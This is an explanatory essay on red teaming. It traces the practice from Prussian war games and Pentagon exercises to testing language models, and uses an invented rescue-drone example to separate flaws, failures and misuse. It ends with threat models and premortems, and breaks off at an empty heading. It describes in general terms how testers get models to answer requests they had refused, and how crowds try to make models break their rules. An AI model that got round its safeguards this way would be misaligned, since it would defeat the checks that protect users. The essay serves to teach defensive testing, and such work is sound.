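# Red teaming AI and defence technology: searching for misuse and judging it

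## What red teaming is and how it moved from war games to AI

A red team is a group that an organisation appoints to challenge its own plans, products or assumptions. The people who own or defend what it challenges are the blue team. Armed forces use red teams to play the enemy in exercises and to find weak points in war plans. Companies and government agencies pay them to break into their own computer networks. Developers of artificial intelligence use them to look for dangerous behaviour in a model, ideally before its public release. The work varies a good deal between these fields, and so does what a team counts as a finding.

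The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, gave red teaming one of its broadest definitions in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003). Its task force had examined red teams across the Department of Defense. It distinguished red teaming from other management tools by its "deliberate challenge", but conceded that the boundary is not sharp. Under this definition, an organisation sets up a red team to challenge the organisation itself. The task force used the term "free red teaming" for similar criticism from uninvited outsiders, such as a critique of missile defence published in 2000 by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group.

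### Three roles, and a difference of vocabulary

Many red teams serve as surrogate adversaries, acting as an enemy or competitor might. A standard example is the US Army's Opposing Force, which plays the enemy at the Army's training centres. Other surrogate adversaries have more latitude. Analysts in a US Navy programme that dates from the early 1970s look for ways an opponent could threaten American ballistic missile submarines. They reason from physics and from what is practicable at sea, without trying to copy the culture of any particular navy. The missile defence programme used a cheaper method. It gave small groups of young officers and civilians, most of them recent engineering graduates, no secret information and asked them to design, and often build, devices that would defeat an American missile defence, using commercial electronics and ordinary machine tools. This addressed a worry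 that the experts had neglected what an unsophisticated opponent could do. Several of the devices went on to flight tests.

A devil's advocate, the second role on the Defense Science Board's list, argues against the organisation's own assumptions and may offer an alternative. In 1998 a commission under Donald Rumsfeld, then a former Secretary of Defense, reviewed the same ballistic missile data as the intelligence agencies, identified other routes that adversaries might take, and reached different conclusions about the threat. Congress created that commission, so the example doesn't quite fit the rule that an organisation sets up its own red team. The remaining role is independent adviser, a board whose members often have experience at higher levels of government or industry and act as a sounding board for whoever appointed them.

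The same task force also distinguished teams that examine a single product or project from teams that examine a whole enterprise. A product team questions design rules, cost, time and quality, and a programme manager can sponsor it. An enterprise team questions the organisation's values and capacity to change, and the chief executive, the board or a cabinet secretary must sponsor it. Much of the change in red teaming as it moved to AI was a shift from examining enterprises to examining products.

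The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) reserves "red team" for a group that rigorously analyses and challenges an organisation's plans, programmes and ideas. It calls a team that takes on the viewpoint or persona of an adversary a "red cell", and warns that people often confuse the two. A red cell may also play an important stakeholder who is not an adversary. A red team's leader has to make sure that the team gets the information it needs about the plan, whereas a red cell works best away from the home side's planners, even in a separate building, so that it knows nothing about their intentions that a real adversary would not know. A British red cell is roughly what Americans call a surrogate adversary. AI companies generally use "red team" for both kinds of group.

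### From the map table to the language model

The term "red team" takes its colour from Prussian war games. In 1824 a lieutenant, Georg Heinrich von Reisswitz, published an improved version of his father's war game, in which umpires moved troops over a large-scale map and worked out losses from written rules. According to *German War Gaming* (Vego, 2012), it was the first such game to mark the opposing sides red and blue. A royal decree soon required every Prussian regiment to play it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) explains that blue stood for Prussia and red for the enemy, but it dates the army's adoption of the game to 1812, which is too early for the coloured version.

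At first the game was used only to train officers. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the general staff from 1857 to 1888, combined games with study of the actual ground and used them to test and refine real operational plans. Alfred von Schlieffen, who held the post from 1891 to 1906, went further and had his officers work through problems mostly from the Red side. From 1897 he rehearsed an invasion of France through Belgium, but Vego reports that none of these games considered the political and economic consequences of marching through a neutral country (some historians think that Schlieffen did see them and misjudged the British). An officer playing Red could show that the march might fail, but the exercise did not address whether Germany ought to make it.

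During the Cold War, red came to mean the Soviet Union, notably in the simulations that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran for the US government. The larger change was that specialists began to play the enemy. Rosenberg's *Being “Red”* describes this change at the US Naval War College. In the 1920s and 1930s, students there played both sides of an imagined war with Japan and assumed that the Japanese navy would fight much as the American one did. Rosenberg thinks this inattention to Japanese tactics contributed to the surprises that the US Navy suffered from Pearl Harbor to Guadalcanal. In April 1976, naval intelligence posted a small permanent "Opposition Team" of two officers, a civilian analyst and a secretary to the college to direct or support play on the Soviet side. Specialists in Soviet methods thus took over a role that fellow students and visiting admirals had filled.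 The posting also dealt with the players' habit of treating the games as personal contests and caring mainly about winning.

Alongside these games, another kind of red teaming developed, in which the red team challenges its own side's judgements instead of playing an enemy. After an Arab attack surprised Israel in the Yom Kippur War of 1973, Israeli intelligence set up a unit to act as devil's advocate against whatever view prevailed. The US Army later founded a school at Fort Leavenworth that teaches officers and officials to challenge assumptions. Majumdar and colleagues connect the school with the intelligence failures before the attacks of September 2001 and in Iraq.

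Computer security applied red teaming to systems that already exist. The US National Security Agency, which protects government communications as well as intercepting foreign ones, began using red teams against classified systems in the 1980s. The best-known case is a 1997 exercise called Eligible Receiver, in which about 30 of the agency's specialists played hostile forces from North Korea, Iran and Cuba. They used laptops from local shops and software from the internet. In less than three months, the Los Angeles Times reported in *In Theory, Reality, U.S. Open to Cyber-Attack*, they got into computers that control electrical grids in several large cities, emergency call networks and the Pentagon's National Military Command Center. The National Security Archive, a non-governmental group that publishes declassified documents, traces the origin of what is now US Cyber Command directly to the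 exercise, but notes that the public knows little about how it was run.

Evidence that a red team broke into a working system is much harder to dismiss than an argument against a plan. A planner can always reply that the enemy would never do such a thing, but the owner of a network has to explain why strangers were inside it. This advantage explains a good part of the method's appeal to AI developers. However, the team usually arrives after someone has decided to build the system and what to build it for.

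Most recently, red teams have begun testing language models. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made such programs familiar. Majumdar and colleagues write that hardly anyone in AI without a military or security background knew the term "red teaming" at that point, and that less than a year later DEF CON, a large hacker conference, hosted the biggest AI red-teaming exercise up to then. In the basic form of this work, testers send the model single requests or hold long conversations with it, and look for wrong or harmful answers.

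A refusal is a response in which the model itself declines to do what a user asks. A classifier is a separate program that inspects requests or answers and can block them. Both are safeguards, which are any measures meant to prevent misuse, whether in the model, the surrounding software or the contract with the customer. A tester who gets no answer needs to know whether a refusal or a classifier was the cause, because a developer can change or remove one without changing the other.

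Language models introduced a new kind of opponent for red teams to play. A red teamer may still play a spy or a criminal, but may equally play a bored teenager or a customer who phrases a question badly, because anyone can use the product without breaking in. Most AI red teams ask whether a finished model can produce a bad answer, which is a narrower question than the one Moltke's staff asked, whether a plan would work. Majumdar and colleagues regard this shift as a loss.

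### Flaw, failure and misuse

"A bad answer" can mean several different things, and an invented example helps to distinguish them. A small company has built software for mountain rescue. A drone photographs a hillside, the software marks and scores each spot that probably shows a person, and a volunteer decides where to send the rescuers. A defence ministry now wants to buy the software, which is dual-use because the same code can serve civilian and military purposes. The company appoints a red team before it replies.

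Suppose the team discovers that the software misses people who wear certain kinds of clothing. An opponent who wants to stay hidden can exploit that flaw. The team needs no ethical theory to report it, because the company sells software for finding people, and missing them is a fault by the owner's own purpose. That purpose is also a standard, and a villager hiding from an army might be glad of the flaw. But the team receives that standard with its assignment, so when it works for the owner it can report the flaw without deciding whether the villager has the better claim.

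A failure in honest use involves no opponent. The software learned from pictures of summer hillsides and does worse in snow. Suppose that in the company's winter trial it finds 95 of 100 adults but only 70 of 100 children (both numbers are invented). Everyone wants the children found, so everyone agrees that a miss is an error. People may still disagree about how many misses are tolerable, and about whether a gap between children and adults is worse than the same number of misses spread evenly. Those judgments depend on values, but they arise only after everyone has agreed on what the software is supposed to do.

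Suppose the software works perfectly. A border force flies it over a mountain pass to find families crossing on foot, and drives them back into the snow. An army flies it over the next valley, finds enemy soldiers and shells them. In both cases the software gives its users the same output it gives rescuers, a position and a score. The red team can't tell these uses apart by measuring accuracy or adding test images, so if it wants to call one of them misuse, it needs a reason from outside the system.

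Misuse is use that causes harm a stated standard forbids. The team has to name the standard because the same act can be misuse under one standard and not under another. If the company's contract rules out any help with choosing targets, shelling the soldiers is misuse under the contract, though it may well be lawful under the law of armed conflict. A team that reports "potential for misuse" without naming a standard tells the company only that its members disapprove of something. Whether to sell to the ministry at all is also a question for an enterprise team in the Defense Science Board's sense, and a team with a mandate to test the detector may never get to ask it.

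The categories are easier to confuse with language models, because one test can reveal two of them at once. A tester who gets a model to answer a request it had refused has found a flaw in a safeguard. Whether the answer would amount to misuse depends on a rule about what the model should not help with, which the testers or whoever instructs them must supply. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 practitioners who design, build or reuse collections of test requests for this work. They conclude that testers construct harmfulness through their choice of requests, categories and measures, rather than discovering it as a fixed property.

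Their comparison of widely used collections supports this. One collection defines harm as whatever human raters marked as harmful when they compared answers. Another counts anything that breaks the model's own safety constraints, and a third uses a fixed list of categories such as violence, hate and self-harm. A model could do well on one collection and badly on another without any change in its behaviour. Interviews with 22 people cannot establish how common each approach is, but anyone can read the definitions and see that they differ.

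### The law of armed conflict as a standard

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, is the most developed standard for military uses. Three of its duties are directly relevant to software that finds people. Distinction requires the parties to tell civilians from combatants and to attack only combatants and other military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan or order an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that spare civilians, and to call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not lawful.

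When the ministry uses the rescue software to look for people to attack, the software becomes part of a decision-support system, which finds, ranks or checks possible targets for a human who makes the decision. The first difficulty is distinction, because the detector has learned to recognise people but not to tell which of them are soldiers. It probably works best on people who are lying still and injured, since those are the people rescuers look for. The law protects soldiers who are too wounded to fight.

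Proportionality depends on an estimate of how many civilians are nearby. The software counts the people the drone can see and misses those under roofs and trees. A rescue team knows this and searches the huts on foot. An officer who treats this count as the total will underestimate the harm to civilians, and may approve an attack that a fuller count would have ruled out. In the rescue service, the same flaw was only a failure in honest use.

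To assess precaution, the red team would look at the person using the screen. An officer who trusts a false mark may kill a shepherd, whereas a volunteer who makes the same mistake loses an hour on the mountain. So the red team would want to know how old the picture is when the officer sees it, whether the score appears beside the mark, how many minutes the officer has to check it against other information, and whether anyone can still stop the attack after that.

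## Setting up the team: its mandate, independence and members

A poor setup could make the rescue company's red team fail before it examines any pictures. If the head of sales appoints the team, gives it a week and asks only whether the detector is accurate, its members can do honest work and still miss what matters about the sale. William Schneider, who chaired the Defense Science Board in 2003, called the Pentagon's record with red teams "mixed at best". His board's task force traced most of the failures to how organisations set up and used the teams.

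### The terms of appointment

Whoever commissions the team limits what it can usefully question. A product manager can act on a finding that the detector misses children in snow, but can do very little about a finding that the company should turn the ministry down, and may have a bonus that depends on the sale. The team needs what the task force calls "top cover", a sponsor senior enough to protect it from the people it criticises and to make them read what it writes.

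The sponsor then has to say what the team is for. Task force members who had served on red teams recalled that they had rarely received a clear objective. Without one, a team tends to work out what the sponsor would like to hear and supply that. *A Simple Handbook for Non-Traditional Red Teaming* (Kardos and Dexter, 2017), written for Australia's defence science organisation, lists four conditions for a useful exercise. The first is clarity about what is being tested, and the others are suitable objectives, a method that fits them, and a plan that the available resources can support.

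The sponsor decides how much access a red team gets. At the time of the task force's review, the US Missile Defense Agency had one red team made up only of British citizens, who studied the American system from unclassified and foreign sources and had no contact with its builders. Such a team shows what a determined outsider could learn. The agency also wanted teams that would probe the builders' assumptions, which requires constant, detailed exchange between red and blue teams. The task force had the impression that the agency found this hard to sustain despite good intentions. A misuse review of the drone software would need this inside access, because outsiders can imagine an army using a person-detector to aim shells, but only someone who has read the draft contract and the ministry's technical requirements can tell whether this customer plans to.

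The team's place in the organisation is harder to get right, since it can be too close to the blue team or too far away. A team that is too close gets "captured", meaning that it comes to depend on the programme and softens its findings. A team too far from the people who decide has little influence, and one that barely talks to the blue team becomes just another outside critic. The task force remarked that the department already had plenty of unpaid critics. It also listed as failures teams that do not take the assignment seriously and teams that leak their findings, after which no decision-maker will confide in them. Teams that play an enemy can also fail by making the enemy think like their own side, or by being too weak, often for lack of money, to challenge the blue team.

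The task force's remedy was "independence with accountability". The team must not be subordinate to the programme it challenges, but it owes its sponsor work that is relevant, on time and confidential. These requirements can conflict, because a sponsor who judges relevance can use that judgement to restrict the team. A sponsor outside the programme has less reason to do so.

Red teams usually start work late. Representatives of US Joint Forces Command, which at the time developed new ways of fighting for all the services, told the task force that they wanted red teams at work before people had invested large sums of money, their egos and their careers in an idea. But a heavy-handed team that starts very early can kill a promising idea before anyone knows what it is worth. In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal departments for Congress, gave similar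 advice about testers. It recommended that the Pentagon require weapons programmes to involve them when first planning an acquisition, and to test repeatedly as the design changes. The Pentagon agreed in full with seven of GAO's thirteen recommendations.

Finally, somebody has to answer the team. The task force asked for a process in which people with authority seriously consider the findings and can act on them in time, and added that this does not oblige them to agree. The young engineers who built devices to defeat American missile defences show why this needs settling in advance. They completed more than a dozen projects, yet the task force could not tell whether the work had much effect on the programme. The Air Force's red team had a blunter measure of success, which was whether its data had changed a development plan or a purchase. (What organisations do with findings they would prefer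 to ignore is a matter for a later section.)

### Two American cases

The Navy's programme to protect its ballistic missile submarines is the task force's best example of a red team that lasted. It spent roughly its first decade on Soviet threats, turned in the mid-1980s to checking the intelligence agencies' findings, and later took on terrorism and the safety of submarines in port. During the Cold War, its standard was that a submarine should survive for hours, long enough to deter a nuclear exchange. Afterwards, the Navy thought in terms of days or months.

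The conditions of the work hardly changed. The programme had steady funding, very able people, access to the details of the submarines and freedom to criticise. It worked closely with the intelligence agencies but did not answer to them. Its head reported directly to a senior official who was outside the submarine programme's chain of management and could order corrections. It also had what the task force called a "shadow" customer, the Navy's own submarine hunters, who always welcomed bad news about the submarines because they could use anything the analysts learned about how submarines can be detected.

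The task force judged the programme mainly by its longevity and reputation, because the weaknesses the programme found are secret. The programme also had unusually favourable conditions. Nobody in the Navy wanted the submarines to be found, so the red and blue teams agreed on what counted as a failure. A team that looks for misuse often lacks that agreement, and its findings may threaten a sale that everyone else in the organisation wants.

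In the Millennium Challenge war game, held in the summer of 2002, the controllers restricted the red team after its early success. Joint Forces Command ran the game, which was one of the largest that American forces had ever staged. About 13,500 people took part, some in live manoeuvres and some in computer simulation, at a cost of around $250 million. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps general, commanded the red side, a fictional state on the Persian Gulf. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the blue side could not intercept them, struck first, and sank sixteen American ships in the simulation. The controllers refloated the fleet and started again. They then made the red side expose its air defences and forbade it to fire on aircraft bringing in blue troops. Van Riper gave up command of the red force partway through and set out his objections in writing.

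The organisers had a serious defence. General William Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, and other officers argued that the game existed to try out a series of new concepts, and that the live troops, ships and aircraft were available only on fixed dates. If the game had ended with Van Riper's first attack, thousands of people would have gone home without testing anything. General Peter Pace, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, likewise said that reviving a force destroyed on the first day allowed nearly two more weeks of experiments. Defenders also said that the simulation had put the fleet closer to the shore than any real commander would have.

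This defence justifies the refloating, but it is much weaker for the restrictions that followed. The organisers had promised the red side some free play, and the Defense Science Board concluded that the exercise was closer to a demonstration than an experiment. Joint Forces Command conceded in its own later report that the limits on the red side had tightened until the ending was scripted. A sponsor may have good reasons to restart a test or rule out a move, but doing so becomes harmful when the sponsor then cites the blue side's victory as evidence that the concepts work. A team can guard against this if its terms require a written record of each restriction, the reason for it and the result that stood before it was imposed.

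### Insiders, experts and people who would bear the harm

Insiders know where the test records are and which engineer to ask. They also suffer from what Kardos and Dexter list as the "curse of knowledge", an inability to see something as a newcomer would. The rescue company's engineers have spent years making a mark on the screen mean a person in need of help, so they think of it that way, while an outsider sees a person's coordinates. But outsiders need time to learn the system and depend on insiders to tell them what there is to examine. The usual answer is a team of both, excluding anyone who built the product or stands to gain from its sale.

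The Defense Science Board warned that many very talented people lack the temperament or motivation for red teaming, and it singled out imagination as a quality to look for. The drone review also needs several kinds of knowledge that one person rarely has. A mountain rescuer knows that injured people lie still and that shepherds sleep in huts. A former targeting officer knows how many minutes someone at a screen actually has for a decision, and a lawyer knows what the law of armed conflict requires in that time.

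People who would bear the harm know things that the rest of the team doesn't. Someone who has crossed the pass on foot can explain when families travel, what they carry and where they shelter from the wind, and so how they would look from above. Such people are hard to bring in, because the company can't easily show a confidential contract to a villager in a place where the ministry may operate, and the villager may run a risk by talking. The team can work through a relief organisation or talk to people who have already left. One villager can't speak for everyone in the valley, but can contribute facts and objections that the others would have missed. The question of whose view of harm should prevail when people disagree needs separate treatment.

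A sponsor who can't find anyone with real doubts may appoint someone to argue the other side, but this substitute did worse than sincere dissent when Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers tested it in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001). They compared discussion groups that had a sincere dissenter with groups in which the experimenters had assigned a member to argue against the majority. In the groups with a devil's advocate, the other members either didn't know the advocate's real opinion, knew that it matched the role, or knew that it contradicted the role. Sincere dissent led people to produce more and better solutions than any of the three kinds of role-play, even the kind in which the advocate was known to believe the case.

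A likely explanation is that people feel they must answer a colleague who means it, but can treat a performance as a formality and return to their earlier view. This suggests recruiting at least one person to the red team who really thinks the sale is wrong. However, the groups in the experiment met only for a short laboratory discussion, nobody's career or contract depended on the outcome, and the dissenters had only arguments to offer. A red team that has made the detector mark a wounded soldier as a target has evidence, which counts even if the person who produced it was only acting as a dissenter.

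### What a crowd can add

Some organisers recruit hundreds of testers. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced the results of one such pilot in January 2025. It had worked with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit group that runs public tests of AI, and with the military health service. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested three language models on summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions. They recorded more than 800 findings of possible weaknesses and biases.

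The pilot's strength was its choice of testers. A nurse or doctor can spot a summary that reads well but omits an allergy, which a security specialist would probably miss. But we can't calculate a failure rate from the 800 findings without also knowing how many attempts the testers made and how many findings describe the same fault. The testers identified potential problems outside the treatment of patients, so the pilot could not show how often clinicians would catch such errors or how often patients would be harmed. The office planned to turn the results into standard tests for future products, which could at least be used to compare models.

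Humane Intelligence also ran exercises that were open to the public. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three from late 2024. One, run with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, was open to any adult resident of the United States, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make three models break their rules in everyday settings: a meal planner that should not give harmful advice about food, a travel adviser that should not invent facts, and a film guide that should not reveal endings. The 30 highest scorers qualified for an exercise at a security conference, where testers targeted office programs and also judged whether a government list of AI risks was useful to them. The third exercise, run with Singapore's media regulator, tested for cultural bias across nine countries and languages.

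The argument for this approach is that a developer's own staff share too many assumptions to find everything, and that general lists of harms do not fit every place where people use a model. Both points are plausible, and the Singapore exercise addresses the second directly. However, people who helped organise the exercises wrote the paper, which describes their design but does not tally what the testers found. No in-house team tested the same models for comparison, so the claim that a crowd finds a wider range of problems remains untested here. We also learn very little about a system that an army might use from a film guide that gives away an ending. Open enrolment attracts volunteers with free time and an interest in AI, and the residence rule would have excluded the family on the mountain pass.

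### The strain on members, and their right to decline

Red teamers may spend whole days reading or looking at abuse, or working out how they would commit it. Content moderators also see terrible material, but red teamers have to produce it, by thinking and writing like someone who wants to cause harm. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), by Sachin Pendse and colleagues, treats this as a workplace safety issue. It compares red teamers with actors, therapists, conflict photographers and content moderators, and draws on how those professions protect their members. Actors, for example, have routines for stepping out of a role after a performance.

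The paper argues by analogy and does not measure how many red teamers suffer or how badly. Other evidence suggests that the strain depends on working conditions. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic hired crowdworkers to attack language models. They warned the workers about the content, told them to stick to topics they could tolerate, and asked them afterwards how they felt. Most said they had enjoyed the task. But these workers chose their own topics and could stop when they liked, unlike an employee whose job is to test a model for child abuse material every week.

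The team's terms should let members decline a task without penalty. A contractor who would lose a day's pay by refusing, or an officer who expects a critical remark in the next appraisal, is not really free to refuse. The sponsor can help by naming a substitute for the worst tasks, rotating people through them, and paying for counsellors who do not report to the employer. Members may also decline for reasons of conscience. A tester may be willing to look for faults in drone software but not to help design the targeting trial that would reveal them. The leader should record that the team did not run a test, so that readers do not mistake the gap for a clean result, but should not record who refused it.

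### Less time and fewer testers at the Pentagon

Every term discussed so far takes time to meet, and the Pentagon has been trying to move faster. The Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense has called itself since 2025, adopted an AI strategy in a January 2026 memorandum by its secretary, Pete Hegseth. The memorandum directs the department's AI office to arrange deliveries with vendors so that the latest models can be deployed within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. It also sets up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. The memorandum lists test and evaluation among the "blockers", alongside contracting and hiring.

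The 30-day wording requires an arrangement that makes fast deployment possible. It does not order every model into service by day 30, although Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, read it as a requirement to adopt. Practice has been slower. The department approved a version of ChatGPT for unclassified work at the end of August 2026 after months of security testing, according to Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. But even if 30 days is only a target, a tester who asks for a fifth week now has to explain the delay, and much of the first four weeks will have gone on getting access, learning what the users intend and writing up the results.

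The waiver power may matter more than the deadline. The board cannot waive testing that Congress has written into law, but it can waive rules set out in memoranda, strategies and guidance. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a review from October 2026, recounts that the department's rules on responsible AI rest largely on such documents. GAO also reports that the AI office, which both promotes AI across the department and oversees its responsible use, used to report directly to the deputy secretary. Since August 2025 it has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering, who also heads the Barrier Removal Board. In the submarine programme, by contrast, a senior official outside the programme heard its findings. The oversight work is also short of staff. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that it had filled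 three of ten authorised posts by February 2026. The department counted 378 uses of AI that month.

Hegseth had already cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983 to give an independent view on whether weapons work in combat. His order of May 2025 left it with 30 civilian posts, a loss of between 63 and 76 per cent of its civilian strength, depending on the starting figure. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives 126 authorised posts, the table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89, and Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) counted 82 civilians actually at work. The office had recovered to 45 posts by January 2026.

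The number of weapons programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 to 173 in a year. The cuts do not explain the whole drop, since GAO found that some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended. But the remaining staff told the auditors that they each had more programmes, often in fields they did not know, and that electronic warfare was a particular gap. The order also ended the contract with the institute that held the office's test data. Senator Warren's office (2026), which published a letter opposing the cuts, quotes GAO's finding that staff worked for about two months without access to the data. For a time, much more junior staff also took over the duties of the office's top civilian deputies, who had ranked roughly with a two-star general when they dealt with the armed services.

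GAO concluded that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings, though it had not confirmed any case of this. It also said the changes had simplified some of the office's work. The office tests whether a weapon does its job and survives in combat, not whether someone will misuse it. The changes still weaken misuse review indirectly, because they leave the department with fewer independent people who have the rank to demand access and the experience to know what a vendor's test leaves out.

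There is a real case for fielding military AI quickly. Hegseth's memorandum describes a race in which moving slowly is riskier than fielding systems that are imperfectly aligned with their users' aims. Commercial models change so fast that a year-long review would approve a model that was already obsolete. Soldiers who try a tool in the field may report within days a fault that a laboratory would not find in months. Kane and Chaudhry criticise the strategy but agree that many of the barriers it removed should have gone long ago, and that it makes no sense to test a model only once if it keeps changing. In a November 2025 speech reported by Defense News, Hegseth said the Pentagon would deliberately take more risk in buying weapons to reduce the risk to troops in combat.

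That trade is most convincing when the same people bear both risks. A soldier who gets an imperfect drone early may be safer than one who waits two years for a better one, but someone the drone mistakes for a combatant bears only the added risk. The argument is also a better case for frequent testing than for less testing, since a department whose models change every few weeks needs people who can test them that often. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the Pentagon raised the number of AI suppliers on its most secret networks from one to eight without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate them. They add that haste can backfire, because operators stop using tools when nobody has worked out how they fail. By their account, the Pentagon also missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, so it is too early to say what the faster approach has delivered.

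### A charter for the rescue-drone review

The rescue company is small and nobody is waiving its rules, but the ministry and the head of sales both want a quick answer. The chief executive could set out the terms on one page. All the numbers here are invented.

1. The chief executive appoints the team with the board's consent. The sales department has no say over its members, its budget or the wording of its report.
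2. The team asks who could use the detector to cause harm, and whether the company should sell to the ministry at all. When it calls a use misuse, it names the standard that forbids it.
3. The team sees the software, the winter trial results, the draft contract and everything the ministry has written about its plans. If anyone withholds something, the report lists it.
4. The five members are an engineer who did not build the detector, a mountain rescuer, a former targeting officer, a lawyer who knows the law of armed conflict, and an aid worker who knows the people who cross the pass. At least one of them opposes the sale.
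5. Work begins before the company quotes a price and lasts six weeks. Only the chief executive can shorten it, and the report then lists the tests that the team dropped.
6. Anyone who restricts a test gives the reason in writing. The team records the result that stood before the restriction.
7. Members may decline any task without explanation or loss of pay. The report mentions the missing test but not the member.
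8. Members keep the findings confidential unless the law requires them to speak.
9. The team presents its report to the board in person. Within 14 days the board answers each finding in writing, with the name of the director who accepted or rejected it.
10. The team meets again if the ministry asks for a new use or the company changes what the detector can recognise.

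## Searching for harmful uses before the technology is built

The rescue company's red team can begin before anyone writes the military version of the detector. Its members have the draft contract, the ministry's requirements and what they know about mountains, armies and law. They search for harmful uses on paper, using methods that are more systematic than a conversation. This costs little and happens early enough to change a design or stop a sale. But if the team imagines the wrong thing, nothing on paper will correct it, whereas tests on a working system might.

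### Who would do it, and with what

The usual place to begin is a threat model, a written account of who might misuse a system, what they want and what they can do. In its simplest form this is a table with one row for each actor. The team lists the actors, writes down each one's aim as the actor would put it, and then adds what the actor can already do and what the actor still lacks. The last column repays the most effort, because a safeguard generally works by keeping something out of someone's reach. For the detector, the invented table might start like this:

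| Actor | Aim | Already has | Still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army unit | Find people to attack | Drones, artillery, radio links | A detector that works over wider ground and at night |
| Border force | Turn families back on the pass | Patrols, helicopters | Access to the ministry's copy |
| City police | Follow people home from a protest | Drones, street cameras, legal powers | Software that links the marks in one picture to those in the next |
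| Opposing army | Make the ministry's officers shell the wrong place | Dummies, heaters, old uniforms | Knowledge of what the detector marks as a person |
| Landowner's guards | Keep villagers off disputed grazing | A shop-bought drone | A copy of the software |

Three of these rows describe public bodies in the customer's own country, although people who fill in such a table tend to think of enemies and criminals first. A ready-made list of stakeholders helps counter this habit. In 2010 DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, asked for one from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The summary of the resulting framework, *Emerging and Readily Available Technologies and National Security*, lists stakeholders ranging from researchers and military users to police forces, adversaries, noncombatants and other nations, with questions for each. For police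 and civilian users, the question is whether a domestic version of a military product raises concerns that the military version does not.

Engineers filling in the capabilities column may also assume that only a state could interfere with a system, because they know how hard it was to build. Devitt, Gan and colleagues (2020) recall in *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, a report for Australia's defence science organisation, that in 2009 insurgents reportedly used a $26 program to intercept unencrypted video from an American Predator drone. They also expect the number of possible attackers to grow as AI gets cheaper, so a team should date its table and fill it in again later.

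### Explaining a disaster that has not happened

A table shows who might want to misuse the detector, but not how a series of ordinary decisions might let them. A team can hold a premortem to explore this. The psychologist Gary Klein recommended the method to project managers in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). The leader briefs everyone on the plan and then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each member, working alone, writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including those they would normally keep to themselves because of tact or office politics. They then take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until the list is complete. Afterwards the manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

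Klein argues for this mainly because people with doubts often stay silent while a plan is taking shape, and a leader who asks them to explain an imagined failure makes voicing doubts part of their job. In *The premortem*, Collins retells one of Klein's examples, from a military project to write software for planning air campaigns. A team member who had been silent until then said the algorithms would not run efficiently on laptops in the field. It turned out that the developers knew a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

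For a misuse review, the script has to describe misuse instead of failure, because a misused product has usually not failed from the seller's point of view. The rescue company's team leader might announce that three years have passed, the detector works well, the ministry has renewed its contract, and a newspaper has just shown that the police use it to follow protesters home. The members then write down how this could have happened. One writes that nobody at the company asked who else had a copy, and another that an engineer added tracking from one picture to the next because mountain rescuers had wanted it for years.

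The experimental evidence for premortems is weaker than their reputation suggests. Klein cited a single study, which Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989. In it, people who explained an event as if it had certainly happened gave about 30 per cent more reasons than people who explained why it might happen. Klein wrote that such hindsight improves the "ability to correctly identify reasons" by 30 per cent. But the study counted the reasons and did not assess their quality, as Collins points out, so it does not show whether premortems give red teams more useful ideas.

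Later experiments mostly measured confidence, though losing confidence is an improvement only for people who had too much of it. In 2010 Veinott, Klein and Wiggins had 178 university students assess a lockdown plan for an influenza outbreak. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost about twice as much confidence in it as students who listed pros and cons, or only cons. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, also found a drop in confidence among 53 students who assessed a university's response to a possible security breach. They found no significant difference between people who held a premortem alone and people who held one in a group, but that comparison had only 43 students and could easily have missed a moderate difference.

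The best evidence on quality comes from Gallop's doctoral project, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, which tested 101 experienced programme managers and engineers in teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to give a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. Some teams had training in the premortem and others in ordinary brainstorming, and a panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which training each team had received. The premortem teams found more risks that the panel rated as both creative and plausible. They were also better at spotting the rare, severe risks that people had missed in the real case behind the scenario. That is quite close to a red team's task, but nobody in the scenario wanted the torpedo to go wrong, whereas someone who misuses a product will adapt to whatever safeguards the team recommends.

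Premortems can also lead people to blame causes outside their control. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) describes three preregistered studies and a pilot, in which 2,345 participants predicted sports results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Imagining failure reduced their overconfidence, but it also led them to blame outside causes such as the weather or bad luck, and it didn't affect whether they then did anything to improve their results. In a misuse review, the equivalent is blaming a rogue officer. The leader can counter this by asking each member for at least one reason that starts with a decision the company itself made.

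### Stories from outside

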